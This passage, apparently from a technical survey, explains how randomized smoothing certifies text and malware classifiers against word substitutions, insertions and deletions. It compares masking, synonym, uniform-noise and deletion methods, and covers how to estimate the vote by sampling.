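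Masking harms news topic classification much less than sentiment classification. At 90% masking, the SST-2 classifier does no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues explain this with a sentence whose only positive word is "love". Most masked copies show that word only if the masking rate is below 50%, but certifying the prediction against even one changed word requires a rate above 50%. No masking rate therefore lets the classifier rely on "love" and also certify its prediction. The 81.4% accuracy at 80% masking suggests that most of the sentences contain more than one clue to their sentiment.

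Light masking can improve accuracy. On long IMDB film reviews, masking 30% of the words raised accuracy from 91.5% to 93.0%, perhaps because the model relied less on irrelevant words. However, the bound certifies nothing at that masking rate.

Zeng and colleagues also compare the five words out of 43 (11.6%) that they certified with the eight pixels out of 784 (1.0%) that Levine and Feizi certified on handwritten digits. Most of the difference in percentages comes from the length of the inputs, although Zeng and colleagues attribute it to a tighter bound. The masking bound depends on the number of changes and hardly at all on input length, so certifying eight changes requires a masking rate above 91.7% whether the input has 784 positions or 100.

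### The extra factor in RanMASK's bound

The tight bound assumes that f gives c on every copy of x that shows a changed position. Zeng and colleagues use a smaller number, the probability b that f gives c on such a copy. These copies contribute bΔ to p_A, and the copies that x and x' share contribute the other p_A − bΔ. The adversary can't change f's output on the shared copies, so p_A − bΔ is a valid lower bound if b is known for the positions that the adversary changes. However, b may differ among the 962,598 ways to choose five positions out of 43.

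To estimate b, Zeng and colleagues averaged it over 200 random sets of positions per text. The average was very close to p_A, so they used p_A in place of b. But this agreement holds for any classifier. Every copy has the same number of visible words, so these words overlap the same share of all possible position sets. Averaging b over all the sets therefore weights each copy equally and gives exactly p_A.

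The substitution can produce a false certificate. Suppose a 20-word text has five words that are strong clues to c, and each masked copy keeps two words. Of the 190 possible copies, 85 keep at least one clue, and f gives c on all of them and on 91 of the other 105. Then p_A is 176/190, or 0.926, and the RanMASK bound for five changes is 0.926 × (1 − 0.447) = 0.512, which certifies the text. But if an adversary replaces the five clues with words that make f choose another label, c gets only 91 of the 190 votes, or 0.479.

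Chen and colleagues object that RanMASK makes no allowance for sampling error in b. They state that correcting properly for sampling error in all the estimates at once would bring the bound back to p_A − Δ. They give no calculation, and a small gain might remain if f makes mistakes evenly across all copies. In that case, knowing b exactly would raise the bound for five changes from 0.540 to 0.561 at p_A = 0.95 and β = 0.9. The factor b matters more at lower values of p_A. With p_A in place of b, RanMASK certifies five changes from a p_A of about 0.85, while the tight bound requires 0.91.

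### Replacement from the whole vocabulary

Uniform noise can replace a token with any token in the vocabulary, so it can turn x into any text of the same length, though usually with a tiny probability. If p_A = 1, then f returns c on every text of that length, so p_adv = 1 for any number of changes, and the ceiling that limits masking does not apply.

This helps only when p_A is extremely close to 1. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and β = 0.9, certifying seven changes requires p_A above 0.99989, or at most about one wrong copy in 9,500. If all of 100,000 sampled copies get the right label, uniform noise certifies ten changes at 99.9% confidence, while masking certifies six. With RanMASK's 5,000 copies and 95% confidence, the lower limit on p_A is only 0.9994 even if all the copies agree, which is too low to certify seven changes.

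At smaller radii the two kinds of noise have almost the same requirements, as the table shows for β = 0.8.

| Changed tokens r | Least p_A, masking | Least p_A, uniform noise, 256 values | Least p_A, uniform noise, 30,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70000 | 0.69686 | 0.69997 |
| 2 | 0.86000 | 0.85374 | 0.85995 |
| 3 | 0.98800 | 0.97899 | 0.98792 |
| 4 | none | 0.99494 | 0.99996 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, uniform noise certifies at least as many changes as masking at equal p_A, β and voting threshold, and that the two become equal as the vocabulary grows without limit. The proof compares how p_A contributes to the vote on x' under each method when the classifier is the worst possible. Under masking, the first 1 − β^r of p_A adds nothing to that vote, and each further unit adds one unit.

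Under uniform noise, the worst classifier also begins with the copies that are likelier to come from x than from x'. These have a total probability of at most 1 − β^r, because the noise changes all r positions with probability β^r, and the resulting copies contain none of the original tokens at those positions, so they cannot be likelier to come from x. By the point where masking starts to add one unit of probability under x' for each unit under x, uniform noise is therefore adding at least as much. The argument assumes that the noise is more likely to keep a token than to turn it into any particular other token, which holds at any practical noise level.

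Chen and colleagues also show that the radius can't increase with |V| once the vocabulary has more than about r + 1 tokens, a size every real text vocabulary far exceeds. They conjecture the same for smaller vocabularies.

The theorem compares masking and uniform replacement at equal p_A, but the same model will rarely have the same p_A under both. A masked copy gives the classifier more information, because filling each mask with a random token turns it into a uniformly noised copy, and the random tokens can't then be reliably told apart from the original ones. At β = 0.9, a masked copy of a 43-word report shows about four words, all original, while a uniformly noised copy mixes those four with 39 random words. Models such as RoBERTa are also pretrained on masked text.

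This advantage can outweigh the theorem even when it is small. For up to three changes with a vocabulary of 30,000, the values of p_A required in the table differ by less than 0.0001, so masking certifies as much if it raises p_A by 0.0001. When Chen and colleagues smoothed safety filters built on four language models, masking gave the larger average radius on two of them, and uniform noise was ahead by only 0.02 tokens on the other two.

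With either kind of noise, another model can turn the noisy copy back into readable text before it goes to the classifier. This repair counts as part of f, so the bound still applies, and the classifier doesn't need to be trained on noisy text. Whether p_A goes up depends on whether the repair restores the original meaning.

### Replacement by synonyms

SAFER, which Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu published in 2020, keeps the copies readable by replacing each word with a random draw from its synonym list. The list includes the word itself, and every entry is equally likely. The certificate covers attacks that only replace words with their synonyms.

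Suppose first that all the lists have the same length and that the adversary changes one word. A copy can come from both x and x' only if the word it shows at that position is on both lists. Let q be the share of the original word's list that is also on the new word's list. With probability q, the noise draws a word from the overlap, and both inputs produce that copy equally often. The other copies of x can't come from x' at all. For r changed words with overlaps q_1 to q_r, this gives

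p_adv = p_A − (1 − q_1 q_2 … q_r),

which is the masking bound with an overlap in place of each β. Five changes with overlaps of 0.9 cost 0.41, as they do under masking. The certificate has to assume that the adversary picks the substitutions with the smallest overlaps, so the lists have to be searched for them in advance.

If synonyms form closed groups in which every word has the same list, every overlap is 1 and the adversary can't affect the vote, even by replacing every word. Real synonyms don't form such groups. "Fine" may be on the list for "good", but its own list may include "thin", which isn't on the list for "good".

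The formula can fail when the lists differ in length. If the original word has 10 synonyms and its replacement has 20, including all of those 10, the overlap is complete when measured against the original word's list. But x' produces each shared copy only half as often as x does, so p_adv is p_A/2, and even p_A = 1 certifies nothing. The general region bound is correct in this case. WordDP, described earlier, also draws synonyms but uses the privacy bound instead.

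The guarantee doesn't hold if the adversary uses a word outside the lists. A misspelling such as "fo0tba1l" shares no synonyms with "football", so the overlap and p_adv are both zero. Putting the whole vocabulary on every list would make every overlap 1, but as Chen and colleagues point out, it would destroy the meaning of the text, since every copy would be a string of random words.

Random synonym replacement protects against a narrower range of changes than masking does, but it lowers accuracy less. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on unaltered AG News texts, SAFER's synonym replacement gave about 95% accuracy, while masking 90% of the words gave about 91%.

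### How voting misleads attacks

Zeng and colleagues also attacked these defences, and the results do not match what the methods can certify. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, and DeepWordBug misspells them. The table gives accuracy under attack on AG News, with BERT as the base classifier. One version of the smoothed classifier averages the scores that f gives to the copies, and the other counts votes.

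| Defence | TextFooler, averaged scores | TextFooler, votes | DeepWordBug, averaged scores | DeepWordBug, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% | 31.9% | 78.4% |
| 5% of words masked | 13.2% | 68.6% | 23.4% | 77.1% |
| 90% of words masked | 47.3% | 51.9% | 39.6% | 51.8% |

Without a defence, accuracy fell to 5.6% under TextFooler and 16.6% under DeepWordBug. Masking 5% of the words can't certify robustness to even one change, but with voting it appears to beat 90% masking under both attacks. SAFER also does well against misspellings, although its certificate doesn't cover them. Against TextFooler, it had the advantage of using the same synonym table as the attack.

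Zeng and colleagues attribute these results to how the attacks search. Both attacks repeatedly find the word whose change lowers the score most and alter it. With light noise the votes are almost unanimous, so changing one word hardly affects the vote counts, and the attack can't rank the words. Averaged scores make the ranking possible again, and most of the apparent robustness disappears. An attack that changed several words at once, or that didn't rely on scores, could also succeed against voting. The researchers therefore recommend averaged scores for testing a defence, though they still expect voting to help in deployed systems.

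Another version masks words more often when a language model finds them unlikely, since an adversary may have inserted them. On SST-2, with 30% of the words masked and predictions combined by vote, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%. The hypergeometric bound does not cover this version because it assumes that the masked positions are chosen uniformly at random, and here the adversary's words affect which positions are masked.

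### Gaussian noise on binary inputs

Gaussian noise works poorly on token numbers, but one can add it to bits, such as a list recording which words occur in a text. Changing r bits moves the input by a distance of √r, so a Gaussian certificate of radius R covers fewer than R² changed bits. Lee and colleagues compared the Gaussian certificate with their region bound on the black-and-white digits. The first two columns of results are for the same network, trained on random bit flips, and the third is for a network trained on Gaussian noise.

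| | Bit-flip network, region bound | Bit-flip network, Gaussian formula | Gaussian network, Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 3.456 | 1.799 | 2.378 |
| Certified accuracy, 1 pixel | 92.1% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Certified accuracy, 2 pixels | 77.4% | 55.7% | 70.1% |
| Certified accuracy, 4 pixels | 52.4% | 11.9% | 25.2% |
| Certified accuracy, 6 pixels | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |

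As explained earlier, the first two columns differ only in the proof. The third network can learn from the exact noisy values instead of rounded ones, but this recovers only about a third of the difference in average radius.

Sampling causes the zeros in the second column. As on ImageNet, the lower limit on p_A can't exceed 0.99993, so the largest possible Gaussian radius at this noise level is about 2.26, which covers five changed pixels. The region bound covers six changed pixels with a p_A of only 0.9990.

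Lee and colleagues compared discrete and Gaussian noise on ImageNet photographs, where each colour value has 256 levels, using the best noise level for each method and number of changed values. Discrete noise certified 53.8% of the images against one changed value, and Gaussian noise 37.2%. Against seven changed values, the figures were 17.6% and 13.8%.

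## Noise for inserted, deleted and reordered words

A single inserted word voids a Hamming certificate because it shifts every later word by one position. If an adversary puts "Yes" in front of "I truly like this movie" and drops the last word to keep the length at five, every position holds a different word. The Hamming distance is then 5, although the edit distance is only 2.

Noise that covers such edits has to be able to change the length of the text. Deleting words at random does this, but it makes the regions of equal likelihood ratio hard to list, because the same copy can arise in several ways. In "a very very good film", for example, the copy "very good" can come from keeping either "very". If the noise deletes each token with probability β, and a copy z with |z| tokens can arise from x in W(z, x) ways, then

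P(z|x) = W(z, x) (1 − β)^|z| β^(n−|z|).

The likelihood ratio is therefore W(z, x)/W(z, x') times a constant. Counting the ways to produce one copy is quick, but the region bound requires the counts for every copy, and a text of 50 words has up to 2⁵⁰. The counts also depend on which words repeat and where, so two altered texts at the same distance from x can give different bounds. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) considered the region bound intractable here and found another proof in *RS-Del*.

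### Matching copies through a common subsequence

RS-Del deletes each token independently with probability β and joins the remaining tokens. The proof relates x to x' through their longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order. If the adversary changes "a good film" in a long review to "a very good movie", this subsequence omits only "film" from x, and "very" and "movie" from x'.

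Suppose x has a tokens outside the common subsequence and x' has b. With probability β^a, the noise deletes all a of these tokens from x, which leaves a randomly thinned version of the common subsequence. With probability β^b, it deletes all b of them from x', which also leaves a thinned version. The thinned versions follow the same distribution in both cases, so f gives the label c with the same probability, q.

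The other copies of x have a total probability of 1 − β^a. Even if f gives c on all of them, p_A is at most β^a q + 1 − β^a, and this puts a lower limit on q. On x', the worst case is that f never gives c on the other copies, which leaves β^b q. Combining the two gives

p_adv = β^(b−a) (p_A − 1 + β^a).

In the example, a = 1 and b = 2. With β = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95, the bound is 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.1) = 0.765.

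Deletion alone is enough to certify robustness to all three kinds of edit because it can reduce two texts of different lengths to the same shorter text. The noise can differ from the adversary's edits as long as x and x' still produce many of the same copies.

### The radius in edits

A deleted word adds one to a, an inserted word adds one to b, and a substituted word adds one to both. The table shows the bound after r edits of one kind, with values for β = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95.

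| Adversary's edits | Bound on p_adv | Value for r = 5 | Largest certified r |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletions only | 1 − (1 − p_A)/β^r | 0.915 | 21 |
| insertions only | p_A β^r | 0.561 | 6 |
| substitutions only | p_A − 1 + β^r | 0.540 | 5 |

The first two formulas are the same as those found earlier for noise that only deletes words from a word list. The third is the masking bound. Huang and colleagues prove that no mixture of r edits is worse than r substitutions, so the substitution formula covers every text within edit distance r. Setting it to at least one half gives the certified radius

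r = log(3/2 − p_A) / log β, rounded down.

This is the formula for independent masking with the deletion rate replacing the masking rate, so the limit for the text in the table is again log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, or five edits. At the same rate and the same p_A, deletion noise therefore certifies against everything that masking does, as well as against inserted and deleted words.

The published formulas for restricted adversaries count the edits that turn the perturbed text x' back into the original text x, so the row for insertions covers an adversary who deletes words.

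### How tight the deletion bound is

For most texts, no method can prove a larger radius from p_A alone, although Huang and colleagues describe their bound as loose. Suppose the text contains r words that each occur only once, and the adversary replaces them with words found nowhere else in the text. Consider a classifier that always outputs c when a copy contains one of the original r words and never when it contains a new one. On all other copies it outputs c with a fixed probability, chosen to give the required p_A on x. Its probability of outputting c on x' is exactly p_A − 1 + β^r, so no valid method could prove a higher value from p_A.

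The bound can be much too low for other changes, such as swapping two neighbouring words. The copies of x and x' differ only if the noise deletes neither word, which happens with probability (1 − β)², or 0.01 at β = 0.9. The label therefore keeps at least 0.94 of the vote when p_A is 0.95. The common-subsequence bound gives 0.85 for this pair, and counting the swap as two edits gives 0.76.

The difference grows with the number of swaps. If the adversary swaps m separate pairs of neighbouring words, the loss is at most 1 − 0.99^m, so p_A = 0.95 is enough to certify 59 swaps, whereas the certified radius of five edits covers only two.

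Moving a whole sentence also lowers the bound less than its edit distance suggests. Moving the twelve-word sentence in the earlier example can take 24 edits, but only twelve tokens of each version lie outside the common subsequence. With β = 0.95 and p_A = 0.98, the certified radius is twelve edits, yet the bound for this change is 0.98 − 1 + 0.95¹² = 0.52, which still certifies the label.

### Malware as a test case

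Huang and colleagues first tested RS-Del on malware detection, where a detector reads a program as a sequence of bytes and labels it harmless or malicious. Attackers often add bytes to a program, so a Hamming budget fits this task badly. For the detector, they retrained MalConv, a convolutional network, on files with randomly deleted bytes. The table gives results for Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs, along with the largest radius that any classifier could reach at each deletion rate.

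| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median is at or close to the maximum in every row, so a better detector could hardly raise it. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a file of 250,000 bytes keeps about 1,250, and the network still classifies nearly all the files correctly. Certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91%. Deletion reduced accuracy more on a second collection, VTFeed, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%.

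A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file. Huang and colleagues compared it with YARA, a tool that detects malware by matching fixed patterns. In their sample, 83% of the rule matches involved fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with fewer edits than the certificate covers.

The detector can also raise an alarm when fewer than half of the copies look malicious. This increased the median radius for malicious files to up to 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. At this deletion rate, a radius that large requires an alarm threshold of at most about 5% of the copies. The certified radius for harmless files shrinks, but attackers have little reason to make a harmless file look malicious.

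### From malware to language

CERT-ED, the version for text, deletes whole words and extends the proof to more than two labels. Huang and colleagues add an upper bound on the runner-up label. If p_B is the runner-up's share on copies of x, its share after r substitutions is at most p_B + 1 − β^r. The certified label stays ahead up to

r = log(1 − (p_A − p_B)/2) / log β, rounded down.

With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to the earlier one, but with more labels it can certify more edits. For example, if p_A = 0.65, p_B = 0.10 and β = 0.9, it certifies three edits, while the one-half condition certifies only one.

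The experiments compare CERT-ED with RanMASK, the fixed-share masking method, using RoBERTa as the base classifier for both. The datasets are AG News, film reviews, emails, LUN (reliable and unreliable news) and SatNews (real and satirical news). Each table cell gives RanMASK first and CERT-ED second, with 90% of the words masked or deleted.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Texts covered, as a power of ten |
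|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 92.4% / 91.7% | 4 / 3 | 22.9 / 18.7 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 86.9% / 88.3% | 2 / 2 | 14.0 / 14.5 |
| Emails | 228 | 97.7% / 97.8% | 6 / 6 | 37.5 / 38.7 |
| LUN | 270 | 97.9% / 98.3% | 6 / 6 | 34.5 / 37.9 |
| SatNews | 385 | 92.1% / 93.2% | 4 / 5 | 27.8 / 35.1 |

CERT-ED is more accurate on the four datasets with longer texts and less accurate on AG News. Huang and colleagues suggest that masking helps on short texts because it preserves their length, but that hundreds of mask symbols in a long text may make the model's predictions worse.

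CERT-ED's advantage on long texts must come from training, since masked copies contain more information than copies with words deleted. Removing the mask symbols from an independently masked copy gives a randomly deleted copy, so an ideal classifier could never do worse with masks. Results on film reviews support this explanation. At a masking or deletion rate of 95%, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, while CERT-ED still reached 85.6%. The few remaining words held enough evidence, but the masked model had not learned to use it.

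Deletion also makes the copies much shorter. In a later timing test, certifying a film review took 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK.

CERT-ED's speed complicates its comparison with RanMASK under actual attacks. CERT-ED kept higher accuracy on all five collections against three attacks that substitute or misspell words. But Clare, an attack that can also insert words, reduced accuracy on AG News to 67.9% with CERT-ED and 77.3% with RanMASK, even though RanMASK's certificate doesn't cover insertions. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and a timeout counted as a success for the defence. Because CERT-ED answers faster, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to it and 4,253 to RanMASK, so CERT-ED faced the stronger attack.

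### Counting the texts a certificate covers

A radius of three edits and a radius of three substitutions are not the same guarantee, so Huang and colleagues also count the texts within each radius. Consider one edit to a text of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 and no token repeated next to itself. The adversary can produce

- 50 × 29,999 = 1,499,950 different texts by substitution,
- 51 × 29,999 + 1 = 1,529,950 by insertion, and
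- 50 by deletion.

A Hamming certificate of radius 1 covers only the texts in the first line. An edit certificate of the same radius covers the texts in all three lines, which is about twice as many. The insertion count is slightly below 51 × 30,000 because inserting a copy of a token before or after that token gives the same text. At radius 2, the edit certificate covers about four times as many texts as the Hamming certificate.

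Increasing the radius by one has a much larger effect. Huang and colleagues use RoBERTa's vocabulary of 50,265 tokens for their counts. With that vocabulary and a 230-word text, going from six substitutions to seven multiplies the number of texts by about 1.6 million. The gap of seven powers of ten on SatNews is therefore mostly the difference between four edits and five. Comparing counts in powers of ten makes such gains look larger than they are.

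Counts for edit distance are also harder to compute exactly. For CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues use a lower bound that is about ten times too low, so the method's advantage is slightly larger than the table suggests. For both methods, nearly all the covered texts are the original with a few random words in it, which no attacker would choose. The count therefore measures the size of the budget, not how many plausible attacks the certificate rules out.

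### Deletion rates that depend on length

A single deletion rate doesn't suit texts of every length. At a 90% rate, a 30-word message keeps three words on average, which may be too few to classify it. A 1,000-word email keeps about 100, probably many more than the classifier needs, but its certified radius still can't exceed six, the same limit as for the short message.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the rate for long texts. Their rule for a text of n words is

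β(n) = the larger of β_min and 1 − k/n,

where β_min is a fixed minimum rate and k is the number of words to keep on average. With β_min = 0.9 and k = 23, their setting for film reviews, a 1,000-word review has a deletion rate of 0.977. The largest possible radius for substitutions rises from 6 to 29. For long texts this limit is about 0.69n/k, or 3% of the words in this case, so it grows in proportion to the length.

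The rule doesn't reduce the rate for short texts. Without the minimum, a 30-word review would have a rate of 0.23, which is too low to certify even one substitution.

The proof for a fixed deletion rate fails when the rate depends on the text's length, because inserting or deleting a word then changes the rate. Suppose x has rate β and x' has rate β'. When the noise deletes every token outside their common subsequence, the remaining tokens in both copies come from that subsequence, but its tokens are deleted at rate β in x and β' in x'. A classifier could therefore tell x from x' partly by the length of the copy.

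The new proof sorts these shared copies by the number j of tokens they keep. If the common subsequence has ℓ tokens, the probability of keeping a particular set of j tokens and nothing else is

β^a β^(ℓ−j) (1 − β)^j for x, and β'^b β'^(ℓ−j) (1 − β')^j for x'.

The ratio of the two depends only on j, so there are ℓ + 1 regions, and the greedy rule can go through them in order. The region method therefore applies again, but only to the copies that both texts can produce through the common subsequence. As before, the proof counts all other copies as lost. It treats each set of kept tokens separately, so it doesn't have to count the ways a copy can arise.

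The variation in the rate weakens the bound only slightly. For a 460-word review with k = 23, β is 0.95. If the adversary inserts five words, the rate for x' is 0.9505. With p_A = 0.95, the label's share of the vote is then at least about 0.733, compared with 0.735 if the rate had stayed at 0.95.

To certify r edits, the program checks each way of dividing them into insertions, deletions and substitutions. There are (r + 1)(r + 2)/2 divisions, or 66 for ten edits, and the arithmetic takes less than 5% of the running time. Checking these divisions is enough because the rate depends only on length. If the rate depended on the words themselves, the program would have to check every possible x'.

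A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and, for each group, searches for the number of words to keep that gives the largest radius at which certified accuracy stays above a chosen level, usually 75%. The search took 8 to 12 hours per collection on one graphics processor. Huang and colleagues report that the adaptive methods cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than a fixed rate of 90%. Because that comparison uses 90%, the next table adds the earlier CERT-ED results at 95%.

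| Method | Emails, accuracy | Emails, median texts covered (power of ten) | LUN, accuracy | LUN, median texts covered (power of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, 90% | 97.8% | 38.7 | 98.2% | 37.7 |
| AdaptDel, minimum 90% | 97.7% | 38.8 | 97.9% | 38.9 |
| Fixed rate, 95% | 97.8% | 67.0 | 96.1% | 61.4 |
| AdaptDel, minimum 95% | 97.7% | 69.8 | 96.2% | 65.7 |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.9% | 72.7 | 95.1% | 66.9 |

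Most of the gain of 30 orders of magnitude comes from deleting more words, which a fixed rate can also do. Compared with a fixed deletion rate of 95%, AdaptDel+ gains about six orders of magnitude on each collection, or roughly one edit, and loses about one percentage point of accuracy.

The median also does not reflect AdaptDel's largest gains, because the rule makes little difference for texts of average length. With a minimum rate of 90%, AdaptDel raised the mean certified radius on emails from 5.03 to 6.25, and the gain was largest for the longest texts. AdaptDel+ did worse than the other methods on the shortest quarter of LUN, which Huang and colleagues attribute to an unstable search.

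### Separate noise for each operation

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses one kind of noise for each type of attack. It first pads or cuts every text to a fixed length and converts each token into its embedding, the vector of real numbers that the model takes as input. It then describes each attack as a reordering of these vectors, a change to their values, or both. For example, inserting a word amounts to moving a padding token into the text and changing its vector to that of the new word.

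| Adversary's operation | Noise | How the radius measures change |
|---|---|---|
| synonym substitution | replaces words with synonyms, closer ones more often | sum of absolute differences |
| reordering | shuffles positions uniformly | sum of absolute differences |
| insertion | adds Gaussian noise to the vectors | straight-line distance |
| deletion | keeps each vector or sets it to zero | number of changed entries |

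The noise for insertion and deletion changes the numbers in the vectors directly. The noise for substitution replaces one word's vector with another's, and the noise for reordering changes the order of the vectors but not their values.

If the noise shuffles the whole text uniformly, x and any reordering of x produce the same distribution of copies. Reordering therefore can't affect the vote, and p_adv equals p_A however many words move. But the classifier also loses the word order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This may affect topic labels less than labels that depend on grammar. Earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues found that, without a defence, reordering attacks lowered accuracy on five collections by an average of 18.3% for an LSTM, an older type of language network, and 15.4% for BERT.

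The guarantee for insertions is harder to state as a number of words. Suppose an inserted word moves one vector by a distance D. Then m such words move the whole text by D√m, so a Gaussian radius R covers them only if m is below (R/D)². D differs from word to word, so the same certificate may cover inserting one word but not another. A certificate against any single insertion would have to cover every word in the vocabulary at every position.

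Huang and colleagues argue that Text-CRS has an edit-distance radius of zero for any text longer than two words, so they left it out of their experiments. They developed a competing method, but their objection concerns what the certificates cover, not how well the classifier performs. The Text-CRS guarantees still hold for the changes they describe, such as inserting words whose vectors are close enough.

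Zhang and colleagues tested Text-CRS with an LSTM and BERT on AG News, Amazon reviews and film reviews. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% against five representative attacks and describe this as a 64% improvement over earlier methods. That average combines four operations whose radii have different units, so it can't be compared with the certified accuracy of a deletion method at a given number of edits.

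## The price of estimating the vote by sampling

Every bound so far assumes p_A is known, but computing it exactly for a neural network usually requires classifying every possible copy. In practice, one classifies N random copies, counts the votes for the label c, and uses the count to compute a lower confidence limit that replaces p_A. Since p_adv never falls as p_A rises, the certificate is valid whenever the limit lies below the true p_A. The limit exceeds the true p_A with probability at most a chosen α, so the certificate holds with confidence 1 − α.

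This probability refers to the draw of the random copies, not to the share of altered texts that may change the label. If the limit is correct, no altered text within it can change the label. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, stresses that a confidence interval guarantees how often the method errs over repeated use, not that any one result is right. Someone who certifies 10,000 texts should expect at most ten limits that are too high at α = 0.001, and at most 500 at α = 0.05.

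### From votes to a limit

Cohen and colleagues set out the usual procedure:

1. Classify a small set of random copies and take the most frequent label as c.
2. Draw N fresh copies and count the number K that get the label c.
3. Compute a lower limit on p_A from K and N.
4. Abstain if the limit is one half or less. Otherwise, return c and the largest radius that the limit supports, which for discrete noise comes from a table of least p_A per radius.

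The experiments used 100 copies to pick a label and 100,000 to bound its vote. The small first sample is safe because if it picks the wrong label, the lower limit on that label's vote will almost always be too low to certify, and the procedure abstains.

The third step uses a limit that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Each copy independently gets the label c with probability p_A, so K follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the value of p at which the probability of K or more votes out of N is exactly α. At any lower p, that probability would be below α. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies image-matching systems, writes this limit as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1, which standard statistics software can compute.

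For example, if 950 of 1,000 copies get the label c and α is 0.001, the lower confidence limit on c's share of the vote is 0.925. With 90% masking, certifying against five changed words requires a limit of 0.910 and certifying against six requires 0.969, so the certified radius is 5.

### The largest radius that N copies can support

If the true probability is p, all N copies get the label c with probability p^N. Setting this equal to α gives the limit for a unanimous vote,

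α^(1/N).

No model can do better than a unanimous vote, so this limit caps the certified radius. The table shows the cap for three kinds of noise at α = 0.001, and the limit when 95% of the copies agree.

| Copies N | Limit if 95% agree | Limit if all agree | Largest radius, bits flipped with probability 0.2 | Largest radius, 90% masking | Largest radius, 90% uniform noise, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
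| 100 | 0.845 | 0.9333 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.925 | 0.9931 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.943 | 0.9993 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 0.948 | 0.99993 | 9 | 6 | 10 |

The number of copies matters a great deal for bits but hardly at all for masking. With masking, 217 unanimous copies are enough to certify six changes, and the noise makes it impossible to certify a seventh with any number of copies. Beyond that point, more copies help only with texts on which the votes are divided. For those texts, the gap between the observed share and the limit shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many copies. When the votes are unanimous, the gap shrinks as 1/N.

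The cap also depends on α. With 1,000 unanimous copies, raising α from 0.001 to 0.05 raises the limit from 0.9931 to 0.9970 and the largest radius for bits from 4 to 5. Radii at 95% and 99.9% confidence are therefore not directly comparable.

The Clopper–Pearson limit is slightly lower than necessary because K can take only N + 1 values, which makes the actual failure probability lower than α for most values of p_A. Voráček corrects this by drawing an extra random number W between 0 and 1. For a unanimous vote, the limit becomes (α/W)^(1/N), or 1 if W is below α. The failure probability is then exactly α, and he proves that no other valid interval is better. The gain depends on W, and the user has to accept the first W drawn. With 1,000 unanimous copies, the new limit certifies a fifth changed bit only if W is below about 0.02.

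### The deployed vote is also a sample

A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, which takes the majority over all possible copies, but a running system uses only a sample of them. In the masking example from the beginning, an adversary who changes five words can reduce the correct label's share to 0.54. With two labels, a vote among 100 copies would then return the wrong label nearly one time in five.

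Cohen and colleagues handle this with a statistical test that abstains when the top two labels are too close. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They point out that an adversary can make it abstain far more often by choosing an x' for which the vote is almost tied. Confirming a 54% majority at 99.9% confidence typically takes about 1,700 copies. A system that uses fewer may abstain on texts that the certificate covers.

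### Bounding the runner-up as well

The one-half condition needs only one confidence limit, so that limit can use all of α. Comparing c with the actual runner-up can certify more, but the limits for c and the other classes must then share α.

Bojchevski and colleagues compute a separate Clopper–Pearson limit for each of the C labels at level α/C. The individual failure probabilities add up to at most α, so the chance that any limit is wrong is also at most α (the Bonferroni correction). *Position* (2025) instead uses Leo Goodman's 1965 simultaneous intervals. Voráček shows that two limits are enough, one for c and one for the other label with the most votes in the sample. That label may not be the true runner-up, but it has at least as many votes in the sample, so its upper limit is at least as high as the true runner-up's.

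Dividing α requires few extra copies because the width of the interval depends on the logarithm of α. For a unanimous vote, starting from α = 0.001, halving α requires 10% more copies to reach the same limit, and dividing it by ten requires 33% more.

The gain can be larger. In the earlier example with a deletion rate of 90%, exact shares of 0.65 and 0.10 certified three edits. If those shares are estimated from 1,000 copies, the limits at α = 0.0005 each are 0.599 and 0.135. These limits certify two edits, and the shortcut certifies one. On CIFAR10 photographs with Gaussian noise, Voráček measured an average radius of 0.61 when bounding the runner-up's share separately and 0.50 with the shortcut.

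The shortcut can still certify a larger radius when no other label is close to the top one. If all 1,000 copies of a bit string get the label c, the shortcut certifies four flips. Computing a separate limit for the runner-up requires halving α, which reduces the lower limit for c from 0.9931 to 0.9924. The runner-up's upper limit is then 0.0076, which is one minus the lower limit for c and so adds no information, and the certified radius falls to three.

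### Scores instead of labels

Some smoothed classifiers average the scores that f assigns to c instead of counting labels. The region bound still applies with the average score in place of p_A, because its candidate classifiers may output any value between 0 and 1. But the sum of the scores is not binomial, so the usual Clopper–Pearson calculation no longer applies.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any scores between 0 and 1. It gives the limit

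average score − √(ln(1/α) / (2N)).

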